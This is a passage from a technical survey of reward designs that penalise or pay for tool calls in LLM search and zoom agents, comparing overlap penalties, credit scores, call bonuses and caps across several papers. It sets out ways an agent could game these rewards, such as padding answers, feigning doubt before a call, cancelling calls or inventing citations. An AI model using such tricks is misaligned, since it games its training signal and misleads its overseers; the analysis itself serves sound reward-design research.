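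where each s is a share of the agent's valid zooms. The first share, s₁, covers repeats, and s₂ covers crops smaller than 0.02% of the image. The third, s₃, covers zooms that go further into the previous crop after the agent has already done so twice in a row. Ten zooms with two repeats and one tiny crop score −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25. The term has a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for accuracy, and training normalises each term separately within the group.

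An agent can easily avoid the threshold. If it shifts a box sideways by 5% of the box's width, the ratio is 0.95/1.05 = 0.905 and the crop counts as a repeat. With a 6% shift, the ratio falls to 0.887 and the crop no longer counts as a repeat.

No ablation removes the overlap penalty. The paper's ablations remove the loss on failed answers, the loss that teaches the model to judge its own answers, and the masking of a text that the training software inserts. The behaviour of the trained agent is not encouraging about the penalty, however. Another model labelled the agents' trajectories on the VisualProbe test set:

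| Share of trajectories | Ordinary training | Persistence training |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a region to no purpose | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| Repeats a crop that had already failed | 1.6% | 45.2% |
| Checks a tentative answer with a different view | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| Stops too early | 23.8% | 9.7% |

Persistence training explains much of the change. When the agent answers wrongly during training, the software removes the answer, inserts text about inspecting a different region, and forces another zoom. Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 50.0% to 66.0%, so the method evidently made the agent search better as well as longer. But nearly two thirds of the agent's trajectories still contained a pointless return, despite the penalty. Some of these returns probably matched too loosely to reach the 0.90 threshold.

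### When new results mislead

New results may not be useful. The unneeded search for Villanova's enrolment, for example, incurs no redundancy penalty. Searches on unrelated subjects are even less likely to be penalised than related ones, because related queries tend to share some results. An agent under pressure to retrieve new documents can therefore drift away from the question, which may be why the penalty did so little by itself in the 3B runs. The information gain in StepSearch counters this drift, but it requires a list of the necessary documents for every training question.

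Old results can also be useful. The first Villanova search may return a page that names the founders, but the agent skims it and misses the names. A second search for the founders returns the same page, and this time the agent finds them. With three results per search, that one old document adds a penalty of 0.33. An agent may also want to return to a source after finding another that contradicts it. Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty because they saw agents send repeated confirmatory queries, which they believed waste the search budget and encourage hallucination. But a penalty on repeated documents is the same whether the confirmation is needless or would have caught an error.

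### Comparing the answer with and without the search

*TAR* estimates how much the answer relied on the results of calls, regardless of whether those results were new. After a correct trajectory that includes a search, the program computes the probability the model gives to each token of the agent's final response, first with the full context and then with the trace removed. The trace is everything between the question and the final response, including the agent's reasoning, its calls and their results. The question and image stay in the context both times, and the model generates no new text.

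For a response a of L tokens, with question x and trace h, the average difference in log-probability is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \big[\log \pi(a_j \mid x, h, a_{<j}) - \log \pi(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})\big]$$

and the credit score is

$$D = \text{clip}(1 - e^{-\bar{v}},\, 0,\, 1)$$

D is the proportion by which the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls when the trace is removed. If the mean is 0.80 with the trace and 0.32 without it, D is 0.60. If it only falls to 0.76, D is 0.05. The agent's penalty is max(0, 0.15 − D), which is zero in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

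In one of the paper's examples, the agent searched the web for information about a plane crash that happened after its training data ended. D was 0.66, and the agent received no penalty. In another, the agent retrieved six documents to identify a totem pole that was easily recognizable from the image. D was 0.117, and the agent received a penalty of 0.033.

A high score exempts a search from the penalty but earns no bonus, because a bonus would encourage extra calls and word-for-word copying. The exemption still creates a weaker form of the same incentive. An agent whose response would score 0.10 can avoid the penalty by quoting more of the retrieved text, which raises the score because that text is improbable without the trace. D also depends on the length of the response, because it is an average. If four tokens of an answer each lose 2 nats (units of log-probability) and the rest lose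 nothing, D is 0.18 for a response of 40 tokens and 0.12 for one of 60, so padding alone can bring a well-supported answer under the threshold.

### Search rate and accuracy

The experiments used Qwen models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, which could search the web or look up an image in at most two rounds. After imitating example trajectories, each model trained for 50 updates. *TAR* compares its agents with ordinary GRPO and with three designs that penalize resource use. Direct Penalty cuts the reward for a correct answer by 15% for each query, and MMSearch-R1 cuts it by 10% if the agent searched at all. SlimSearcher lowers the reward of correct trajectories that used more calls or more text than others in their group. The averages cover 4,236 questions about images.

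| Method | Accuracy, 9B | Questions with a search, 9B | Accuracy, 35B | Questions with a search, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.7% | 64.1% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 53.3% | 98.7% | 55.2% | 95.5% |
| Direct Penalty | 48.7% | 40.1% | 50.2% | 23.5% |
| SlimSearcher | 42.7% | 32.5% | 42.0% | 19.2% |
| MMSearch-R1 | 49.9% | 45.0% | 53.7% | 45.3% |
| TAR | 53.2% | 79.0% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

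TAR stayed within half a point of ordinary GRPO on both models, while the other three methods scored 1.5 to 13.2 points lower than ordinary GRPO. But those three searched on far fewer questions, so the table alone cannot show that TAR chose its searches better. To address this, the paper simulates a mixture that randomly picks either the MMSearch-R1 agent or the ordinary GRPO agent for each question, with odds that match TAR's search rate. The mixture scored 52.0% with the 9B model and 54.6% with the 35B model. TAR therefore gains about one point from choosing where to search, and the rest of its lead comes from searching more.

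Calls per question also fell by less than the search rate. They dropped by about 14%, from 1.64 to 1.41 with the 9B model and from 1.58 to 1.35 with the 35B model. On questions where the agent did search, calls rose from about 1.66 to 1.78. *TAR* attributes this rise to harder questions making up a larger share of those the agent still searched on. The score may also contribute, because it covers the whole trace, so one useful search exempts every useless search in the same trace. About 30% of the drop in search rate came from tasks whose prompts already included web page text, which gives an agent an easy reason not to search.

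On the questions where ordinary GRPO searched and TAR did not, the two were about equally accurate (73.9% and 73.4% for the 9B model). The agents trained with the three cost-based penalties also did not search on nearly all of these questions. A crude penalty can evidently remove the searches that are safe to drop, but it also removes many others. These figures come from one training run per method.

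### What the credit score tracks

To check whether the score reflects real reliance on the trace, *TAR* used correct search trajectories that the models produced before reinforcement learning, 151 from the 9B model and 171 from the 35B model. It removed each final response and, with tools disabled, had the model write 16 new ones with the trace and 16 without it. The difference in accuracy shows how much the model needed the trace. The rank correlation between this accuracy difference and the average log-probability difference was only 0.25 for the 9B model and 0.21 for the 35B model, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

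When the trace was removed, accuracy on trajectories that scored below 0.15 fell by 60 points for the 9B model and 55 points for the 35B model, although trajectories with such low scores should have lost little. Accuracy on the other trajectories fell by about 88 points. These figures are rough because only 11 trajectories for the 9B model and 5 for the 35B model scored that low, but they suggest that many of the searches the method would penalize were necessary. Removing the trace also removes the agent's own reasoning, which may account for part of the loss.

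A control run also casts doubt on whether the comparison is needed. Without it, the run scored each response only by how improbable it was given the question and image, after rescaling. The resulting 9B agent reached 53.2% accuracy and searched on 77.8% of questions, practically the same as the full method. The useful signal therefore seems to be whether the model could have produced the answer unaided, and attempts with tools disabled measure nearly the same thing. According to the paper, the second pass serves mainly to calibrate the score without fitted constants.

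Over the 9B training run, the share of correct searches that were penalized fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and the mean score rose from 0.31 to 0.45. *TAR* interprets this as weakly supported searches gradually disappearing. But responses that repeat more of the retrieved wording would produce the same trend, and the number of correct trajectories with a search rose from 1,230 to 1,977 per update.

### Calls that were needed and used

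Peng and colleagues test each call separately, for agents that zoom in on images. Their score is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, not to its own response. They compute it at the point where the agent made the call, under three conditions. In the first, the model answers at once. In the second, it makes the call and receives the real crop. In the third, it makes the same call but receives a random patch of the same size from the same image, averaged over three patches. This yields two differences:

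$$D = U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{now}}, \qquad E = U_{\text{real}} - \bar{U}_{\text{random}}$$

D is positive if the call was needed, and E is positive if the agent used what the image showed. The call passes if the smaller of the two, q, exceeds 0.05 and the final answer is correct. It then earns 0.5(q − 0.05), up to a total of 0.7 per trajectory. Any other call costs 0.05. Four calls from the paper show why it takes both differences:

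| Answer at once | Random patches | Real crop | D | E | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.215 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.05 |

The second call helped, but random patches would have helped more, so the improvement did not come from the crop's content. The model already knew the answer when it made the third call. The fourth call led it to abandon a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, only 10% to 12% of the agent's calls passed both tests.

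Ablations separate the parts of this reward. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and the other columns refer to V*.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per question | Calls that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Test of use only | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Test of need only | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Both tests, charge without bonus | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
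| Both tests, bonus without charge | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
| Full method | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The penalty controlled how often the agent made calls, while the bonus did more to raise accuracy. The penalty alone would give most of the possible reduction in calls but only about a seventh of the gain in accuracy. In another run, Peng and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct trajectories. Calls on V* rose to 2.27 per question, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. Restricting the penalty this way was therefore a disadvantage in this setup, where the bonus already protects useful calls and training ignores penalties in groups with no correct answer.

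The last column of the table uses the same test as the reward, so an improvement there is expected. In a separate check, each V* trajectory was stopped after its first call and the agent had to answer. Seeing the real crop instead of a random patch raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the outcome-only agent and by 11.0 points for the agent trained with the full method. This is better evidence than the table column that the fully trained agent had learned to look in the right place.

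### Ways to game the test

Peng and colleagues list the ways an agent might earn the bonus without a useful look, with the part of the reward that blocks each one:

| Behaviour | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Writing the answer into the text of the call | The random-patch condition contains the same text, so a gain common to both conditions cancels in E |
| Making a call whose image does not matter | E is close to zero |
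| Looking after settling the answer | D is close to zero |
| Looping, or sending malformed calls | Each call costs 0.05, even if the answer is wrong |

The table leaves out combinations of behaviours and attempts to manipulate the scoring model (the agent itself), both of which could matter. For example, an agent that already knows the answer could express doubt in its reasoning before making the call. The doubt lowers the score for answering immediately. If the real crop then removes the doubt and random patches do not, the unnecessary call passes both tests.

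The agent could also increase its reward by making two calls that cancel out. Suppose a misleading crop lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, and a second crop restores it to 0.90, while random patches would have left it at 0.40. The first call lowers the reward by 0.05 and the second raises it by 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, so the agent ends up with 0.175 more than if it had answered correctly at the start. The cap of 0.7 limits this gain. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might adapt to the test in longer training.

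Tests of dependence have the same weakness as tests of novelty: they penalise confirmation. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 before it looks, no crop can raise the score by more than 0.03, so the call always fails. A model that is only 70% sure can still earn a bonus for checking. The rule therefore suits an agent whose confidence is accurate, but it discourages an overconfident agent from making the checks it most needs. Peng and colleagues did not test whether confirmatory calls make an agent more reliable on unfamiliar images.

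Testing whether the agent used a result also requires a fair substitute for that result. A random patch is a natural substitute for an image crop, but a text search has no exact equivalent. IG-Search uses random documents, and rewards queries whose results make the reference answer more likely than random documents do. It does not penalize unneeded calls, and it did not reduce searching in *TAR*'s experiments, where it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO but searched on 95% to 99% of questions.

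### What the tests cost

A redundancy penalty needs only a list of documents, so it adds almost no computation to training, whereas tests of dependence run the model again. In *TAR*, scoring took 100 to 160 seconds per update, or roughly 80 to 130 minutes over the whole 9B run. It reduced calls by 0.23 per question at the same accuracy. If a search takes two seconds, the time saved covers 130 minutes of scoring after about 17,000 questions, a number a widely used agent would reach quickly. Turning scoring off halfway through training saved over an hour, but the agent searched slightly more and was 0.7 points less accurate. The control that scores responses without the trace needs only one pass and did about as well, so it looks like the better choice.

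Peng and colleagues report that the test of need and use lengthens each training step by 28%, from 2,320 to 2,972 seconds. Over 188 steps, this adds about 34 hours on eight H100 processors. The test raised average accuracy by 7.2 points but barely reduced the number of calls, so the case for it rests on better answers. Both methods were trained for the same number of steps. In the same training time, outcome-only training could have run 28% more steps, though 7.2 points is a large gap for those to close. Using one random patch instead of three would cut the computation for the test by two fifths and change only about 5% of the judgements about use.

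## Combining costs, caps, changed-query rules and bonuses

Every penalty on calls risks making the agent stop before it finds evidence that is hard to reach. Some designers worry about this more than about wasted calls, so they reward the agent for searching. A bonus for calls gives the agent an incentive to loop, so these designers usually add a limit, a rule against repetition, or both. Other rewards combine penalties and bonuses for several kinds of behaviour, and these can offset one another.

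### Paying the agent to search

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, argue that common training sets teach agents to search too little. A model can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, and Wikipedia contains few contradictions or unreliable pages, so an agent trained on this material learns to accept answers it has barely checked. The researchers built WebPuzzle, a set of about 24,000 training questions that need information from the open web, and used it to train DeepDiver, a 7-billion-parameter agent, with live search engines.

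One reward design adds 1.0 to each correct trajectory that searched, but only if no trajectory in the group answered correctly without searching. This condition keeps the bonus from encouraging searches on easy questions that the agent can answer from memory. The bonus also doesn't grow with the number of searches, so an agent can't increase it by repeating them.

In GRPO, however, this bonus has almost no effect. Whenever the condition holds, every correct trajectory in the group has searched and so gets the bonus. Suppose three of eight trajectories are correct and all three searched. Without the bonus, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.29 for a correct trajectory and −0.77 for a wrong one. With the bonus, the rewards are 2 and 0. The standard deviation and the distances from the mean both double, so the advantages don't change. The bonus can only make correctness count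 for more relative to the format reward. Outcome reward alone reinforces searching in such groups, because only the trajectories that searched succeeded.

Shi and colleagues report that DeepDiver performs about as well on real web questions as DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. That result reflects the whole method, including imitation of DeepSeek-R1's responses and a grader that starts lenient and becomes strict, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the bonus alone.

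Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, pay for each further search instead. Their retry reward is positive for every query after the first, provided the trajectory ends with a complete answer in the required tags. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* writes it as

$$R_{\text{retry}} = \begin{cases} \sum_{k=1}^{N_{\text{retry}}} \gamma^{k-1} & \text{if the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

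If γ is below 1, each retry earns less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, the total is 1 after one retry, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Dao and Le write only that the amount "could potentially diminish" with each retry. If the amount doesn't diminish, this term sets no limit on the total reward an agent can collect.

An agent must give a complete answer to earn the retry reward, but the answer does not have to be correct. With γ = 0.5 and equal weights on the terms, an agent that sends the same query three times and then guesses wrongly earns 1.5 from retries, while an agent that answers correctly after one search earns 1 for correctness. Dao and Le describe another term that would discourage repeating a query. It rewards distinct queries, subtracts for exact duplicates and very similar queries, and adds a bonus for search operators such as "site:".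 An agent could probably collect part of that bonus by adding operators to the same query. The experiment did not include this term and rewarded only correctness, format, retries and retrieving the right passage.

Dao and Le trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on passages about the Apollo 3 mission, with and without the retry reward. They added noise to the search results during training so that first searches failed more often. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the retry reward and 25.00% without it. The test set had only 32 passages, so the peaks represent 15 and 8 correct answers, and each is the best score from repeated tests on the same passages. Accuracy then fell to 0% in both runs, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it. Dao and Le suggest overfitting or unstable training as the cause. The retry reward may have helped early on, but the evidence is weak because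 the peaks differ by only seven answers and both runs later failed.

### Why a bonus needs a limit and a repetition rule

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, pay for calls because their search engine is sensitive to wording. A sensible query can miss a page that uses another spelling or alias, so the agent may have to reword its request many times. A penalty on queries with similar meanings would discourage exactly this behaviour. Their agent, LexiHorizon-9B, can search the web, read pages and PDF files, and run Python. Its reward is

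$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}} - \min(0.05\,C_{\text{rep}},\; 0.5) - P_{\text{fmt}}$$

with a lower and an upper limit on the total. R_acc is 0.9 times a judge model's score for the answer, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. N is the number of tool calls, C_rep is the number of "content repetitions" that the software detects, and P_fmt penalizes faulty formats. Leaving aside the limits on the total, a trajectory without repetitions or format errors earns:

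| Judge's score | No calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 60 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully correct) | 0.900 | 0.945 | 1.035 | 1.035 |
| 0.75 (mostly correct) | 0.675 | 0.709 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| 0 (incorrect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit stops extra calls from outweighing answer quality. Without it, a mostly correct answer that used at least 67 calls would score higher than a fully correct answer that used none. That number is realistic, since the trained agent averaged 54.9 calls per question.

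The limit alone does not stop loops, because an extra call raises the expected reward unless it lowers the expected score by more than about 0.5% in relative terms. An exact repeat leaves the answer unchanged, so an agent that already had a correct answer could gain 0.0045 from each repeat up to the thirtieth call. When the software detects a repeat, the repetition penalty subtracts 0.05, which cancels the bonus from 11 calls. Near-duplicates that escape detection still earn the bonus, but the limit keeps their total to at most 0.135. The repetition penalty is also capped, so repetitions after the tenth add nothing to it. It isn't clear whether C_rep counts repeated calls or repeated passages of text.

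Group normalisation can magnify a bonus just as it magnifies a penalty. LexiHorizon trains on groups of 16 trajectories. If all 16 are fully correct, half with 10 calls and half with 30, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1, a gap of 2. If eight are wrong and the eight correct ones split evenly between 10 and 30 calls, the gap between the longer and shorter correct trajectories is only 0.18. The bonus therefore rewards extra calls most strongly on questions the agent always answers correctly, where more searching is least useful.

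The ablations vary how much text the agent can hold. All the trained versions below received the same bonus. With the "window", the agent sees only its five latest tool results in full but keeps all its reasoning and earlier calls.

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
| Full method | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
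| Context of 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000 | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| No window | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

Two of the three agents trained with the bonus did worse than the untrained model on every benchmark. Rewarding calls is evidently not enough when their results take up too much of the agent's context. The agent without the window averaged 29.5 calls, and the window raised this to 54.9. The bonus stops at 30 calls, so it does not directly reward the later ones. Nong and colleagues attribute the extra calls to less interference from old results. Their ablations do not remove the bonus or the repetition penalty, so it is unknown how much either contributes.

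The window also creates a legitimate reason to repeat a search. In 55 test trajectories, the window removed a result that contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of these, the agent had recorded the evidence in its reasoning. The other 11 all had more than 40 calls, and repeating a query might have recovered the lost evidence.

### Terms that cancel each other

A reward with many terms can rank trajectories in ways its designer did not intend. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests for this before training by making one undesirable change to a recorded trajectory and computing the reward for both versions. The change counts as a successful attack if the altered version scores at least as high as the original.

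The reward they examine is for search agents that cite their sources:

$$R_0 = (1.15\,a + 1.05\,g + 0.30\,c) - (0.80\,v + 0.55\,h + 0.04\,t + 0.004\,\ell)$$

Here a is answer quality, g is how well the evidence supports the answer, c covers output constraints, t is tool cost, v counts invalid actions and ℓ is length. The term h is the average of seven yes-or-no flags for suspicious behaviour, one of which marks a repeated query. Each flag therefore lowers the reward by 0.55/7, or about 0.079. The repeated-query flag subtracts this amount whether the agent repeats a query once or fifty times. Only the tool cost can grow with the number of repeats. If each call counts as one unit of t, two repeats subtract 0.08 through the tool cost, about as much as the flag does.

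When the reward depended only on the outcome, adding a repeated query always succeeded as an attack because it left the score unchanged. Subtracting a penalty for tool calls stopped this, but it also meant that deleting every search from the record, while keeping the answer and its citations, raised the reward by removing the penalty. A penalty for calls on its own therefore gives the highest score to an agent that invents its citations without searching.

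The full R₀ stopped this deletion in all 593 questions that met the test's conditions. Deletion triggers two flags, one for too little retrieval and one for citing passages the agent never retrieved, with a combined penalty of 0.157. Removing about four units of tool cost would offset that penalty. If the original trajectory also contained a repeated query, deleting the searches would remove that flag's penalty of 0.079 as well. A long trajectory could therefore still gain from deletion, unless some other term prevented it. The 593 recorded trajectories evidently did not reach that point.

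The attack that did succeed against R₀ left the searches alone and replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had not retrieved. Liu and colleagues generated up to eight such replacements per trajectory and kept the one with the highest reward:

| Reward | Successful attacks | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 6.66% | −0.489 |
| R₀ plus 1.2 penalty for citing an unretrieved passage | 0% | −1.689 |
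| The same, plus penalties for not searching and for invented citations | 0% | −1.689 |
| All of these, plus four broader penalties | 3.37% | −2.132 |

One stronger penalty closed the gap, and two others added nothing. The largest bundle, which also penalizes repeated queries and excessive retrieval, lowered the average attack's score the most but was worse than the single penalty, because an attack can remove one penalty while triggering another. In one recorded case, the replacement raised R₀ by 0.814, and the new penalty of 1.2 turned this into a loss of 0.386. However, the original had incurred the bundle's 0.8 penalty for citing a passage that the dataset did not list as evidence. The replacement removed that penalty, so the attack gained 0.414 overall.

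The repeated-query penalty did not cause these failures, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Adding a penalty can make an attack more attractive when the original trajectory incurs that penalty and the altered one does not.

Liu and colleagues also trained two agents on matched budgets, one with R₀ and one with the stronger citation penalty. With the stronger penalty, citation precision was 2.0 points higher and exact match was 1.4 points higher, though the exact-match difference could be zero. But only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories triggered the penalty. They fell into seven of about 7,300 groups, and in two of those the penalty cancelled out because it applied equally to the whole group. With only one run per reward and so few affected groups, ordinary variation between runs could plausibly explain the gains. The audit provides stronger evidence about how a reward ranks trajectories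 than about what agents learn.

### Repeats that are sometimes necessary

A rule against identical calls needs more care when tools can fail. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, train customer-service agents whose tools sometimes time out, return errors or give wrong data. Sending the same call again is then often the right response. Their reward for a completed task is the product of two factors, eff × rep, where

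$$\text{eff} = \max\big(0.3,\; 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\, T - 12)\big)$$

and T is the number of turns. The factor rep is 1 with no more than two identical calls, 0.5 with three, and 0 with four or more. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3 for the share of required actions that the agent performed, multiplied by the same rep.

The first 12 turns carry no penalty, and each later turn lowers the factor eff by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.3 at 47 turns. Training episodes end after 25 steps, so if a step is a turn, eff never falls below 0.74 and the floor has no effect. The repetition rule is far harsher. A fourth identical call removes the whole reward, even in failed attempts, which a correctness gate would exempt.

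The thresholds nearly match the way the tools fail. The software allows at most two random failures in a row on one tool, so an agent may need a third identical call to get past them but should not need a fourth. Each call has a 26% chance of an explicit error, so two errors in a row happen in about 7% of cases. An agent that then retries successfully loses half its reward, despite having done nothing wrong. The third call is still worth making, because it leaves a reward of 0.5, while an unfinished task can earn only 0.3. The rule could also penalize an agent that checks the same order several times while its status changes.

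The penalty did not prevent loops by itself. Training also needed a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues report that without the KL penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the repetition rate rose above 80%. One possible reason is that once every trajectory in a group loops, all of them score 0 and the group provides no signal to stop looping. Their software also ignores groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01, which helps prevent magnified penalties. For example, if 15 of 16 completed attempts take 12 turns and one takes 13, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and the group has no effect on training.

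With failures switched on, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success on held-out tasks from 20.1% to 26.4%. Adding prompt text about which tools tend to recover raised it to 36.9% without any training, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. These comparisons do not separate the effects of eff and rep from those of the rest of the training.

### Paying for variety instead of quantity

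Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, pay for the number of different tools an agent uses. Their 20-billion-parameter agent collects documents for another model that writes the answer. Besides several kinds of search, it can read a document, review earlier ones, check a claim against them, and edit its list of selected documents. The bonus for ν different tools is

$$0.15 \times \min(\nu/6,\; 1)$$

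so each new tool earns 0.025, up to six. A second call to the same tool earns nothing, which gives the bonus a built-in limit and removes the incentive to repeat a call for its own sake. The agent can still call a tool once for no purpose except the bonus.

A separate turn penalty begins at turn 20 and never exceeds 0.02, with a hard limit of 40 turns. The bonus for trying one more tool is larger than the maximum turn penalty. Both the bonus and the penalty are small compared with the rewards for finding and selecting the right documents, which can add up to 3.2. They matter most when those larger rewards are equal across a group. For example, if every trajectory selects only irrelevant documents, the bonus still applies, and the normalised advantages favour whichever trajectory tried the most tools.

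Two runs that differed only in the variety bonus gave these approximate results near the end of training:

| Measure | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Different tools per episode | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Share of relevant documents in the final list | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Without the bonus, the agent relied on a tool that runs up to five searches at once. It found relevant documents but often left them out of its final list. The bonus thus shifted effort from searching to checking and selecting. Jiang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the reward has to make the other tools worth using. The comparison uses only one pair of runs, but it is a direct ablation of a bonus, and LexiHorizon has no such ablation.

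### Charging for retrieval and matching together

An agent that looks up records and then tests whether they match could waste calls at both stages. A reward for training it might penalize calls at both stages, cap the total penalty and require the query to change between calls. Published designs apparently use these features only separately.

*CaRL-EM* (2026) combines costs, a cap and bonuses to train an agent for entity matching, the task of deciding which record, if any, describes the same thing as a given one. The agent can examine one candidate, compare two, choose from a short list, or stop and decide. Each operation that calls a language model adds to a cost that lowers the reward. Further terms reward stopping before a deadline and penalize early decisions with low confidence. A limit on calls per candidate can also block the agent from examining the same candidate again. A rule about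 changed wording would not apply, because the agent selects candidates instead of writing queries.

*Dep-Search*, by Liu and colleagues, penalizes two operations, retrieval and question splitting, and doesn't cap the total penalty. *Search-G1* caps its penalty for repeated searches but doesn't require the searches to differ.

### Ten repeats, ten rewordings and four useful searches

The differences between the main penalties are easiest to see on the same set of trajectories. Suppose an agent answers a question about the population of Lyon correctly in two separate attempts:

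- In one attempt, it sends "population of Lyon 2020" ten times and gets the same five pages each time.
- In the other, it words the request in ten different ways and again gets the same five pages each time. Each pair of queries shares one word out of nine.

In both trajectories, the first search was enough. In a third, the agent has to answer which of four cities was largest. It searches for "population of Lyon 2020", then repeats the query for Marseille, Toulouse and Nice. Each search returns five pages, and each of the last three searches includes one page that the agent has already seen.

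The flat cost below is 0.02 per call, and the capped version limits the total to 0.10. The word-overlap penalty is a tenth of the average similarity between queries, as in DeepDive (Lu et al.). The result-overlap penalty adds up the share of pages in each search that earlier searches already returned, as in StepSearch (Wang et al.), but multiplies the sum by 0.02 to put it on a scale similar to the other penalties.

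| Penalty | Ten identical calls | Ten reworded calls | Four useful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cost | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| Capped cost | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Word overlap | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Result overlap | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.012 |

The flat cost penalizes a useful call as much as a repeat. The cap removes the penalty for every call after the fifth, so the four useful calls receive nearly the same total penalty as either loop. The cap's exact terms also matter, because RetroAgent's rule, which allows 20 calls without penalty, would penalize none of the three trajectories.

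The word-overlap penalty deducts more than five times as much for the four useful searches as for the ten reworded ones. Of the four penalties, only result overlap deducts a lot for both kinds of loop and very little for the useful searches. At the scale StepSearch uses, without the factor of 0.02, it would deduct 9 for each kind of loop and 0.6 for the useful searches. But result overlap would deduct nothing for ten irrelevant searches that each returned new pages, while the flat penalty would deduct 0.200.

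The combined rewards have similar gaps. The next table shows the net change in reward from call-dependent terms when the answer is fully correct. The values hold if each call is one turn and one unit of tool cost, and if the repetition rules detect every identical call but no other queries.

| Reward | Ten identical calls | Ten reworded calls | Four useful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₀, audited in *HERALD* | −0.479 | −0.400 | −0.160 |
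| Bench2Robust | −1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| LexiHorizon | −0.405 | +0.045 | +0.018 |

Bench2Robust removes the whole reward for the identical calls but does not penalize the reworded ones, which fit within the 12 turns allowed without penalty. LexiHorizon gives a higher reward for ten reworded calls than for four useful ones because it is designed to count rewording as effort. However, its reward does not distinguish a rewording that finds a new page from one that returns the same five pages.

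When every answer in a group is correct, even small differences in reward produce large advantages. If half the trajectories contained ten rewordings and the other half contained four useful searches for the same question, the word-overlap penalty and LexiHorizon's bonus would both give the trajectories with rewordings an advantage of +1, although their rewards would be only 0.049 and 0.027 higher, respectively.

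## Stopping loops without a repetition penalty

Every penalty compared so far either misses some wasted calls or punishes useful ones. To reduce loops without a penalty, a developer can rely on the outcome reward alone, train the model on examples of its own loops, or change how the environment responds to a repeated call.

### Outcome reward alone

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to search the web and read pages. The model first imitated 68,231 trajectories from a stronger agent. The researchers had discarded any trajectory that repeated the same tool call more than three times, but the trained model still looped. Repeating a query or revisiting a page was a dominant failure among the questions it got wrong.

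They then applied GRPO with an outcome reward and no penalty for length or repetition. Over 420 training steps, the averages changed roughly as follows:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Response length (tokens) | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Turns | 30 | 24 |
| Attempts cut off at the length limit | 28% | 2% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to stop repeating futile actions. They did not count repeats but infer this from shorter trajectories and fewer cut-offs. The inference is plausible because, if every cut-off attempt failed, cut-offs fell from about half of all failures at the start (28 of 58 percentage points) to about 7% at the end (2 of 30).

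The length limit probably made this possible. An agent that loops until it runs out of tokens never writes an answer, so it scores below any attempt that succeeds. Calls rose by 22% in VGR-Searcher under a similar reward. There, the software made the agent answer when its context was nearly full, so a long loop could still end in success.

The choice of questions also helped. Before each training stage, Qu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question and kept only those questions with one to seven correct answers. This removed most questions on which every attempt succeeds and so the outcome reward gives no signal.

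An agent still loses no reward for a loop that ends in time for a correct answer, or for an unneeded search, which is consistent with the rise in unneeded searches that Tang and colleagues measured. Tool calls also don't fall steadily under the outcome reward. They fell sharply in LiteResearcher's first stage, which had limits of 32,000 tokens and 40 turns, then rose again in the second, which had harder questions and limits of 48,000 tokens and 60 turns, while accuracy improved. If the 420 steps in the table include part of the second stage, the higher token limit also explains some of the fall in cut-offs. No run used a repetition penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would have removed more loops.

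### Learning from the agent's own loops

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, train the model on its loops directly. Their detector compares each step with all earlier steps in the attempt. If a_t is the tool call at step t, o_t is its result, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order, then step t is a looping action when

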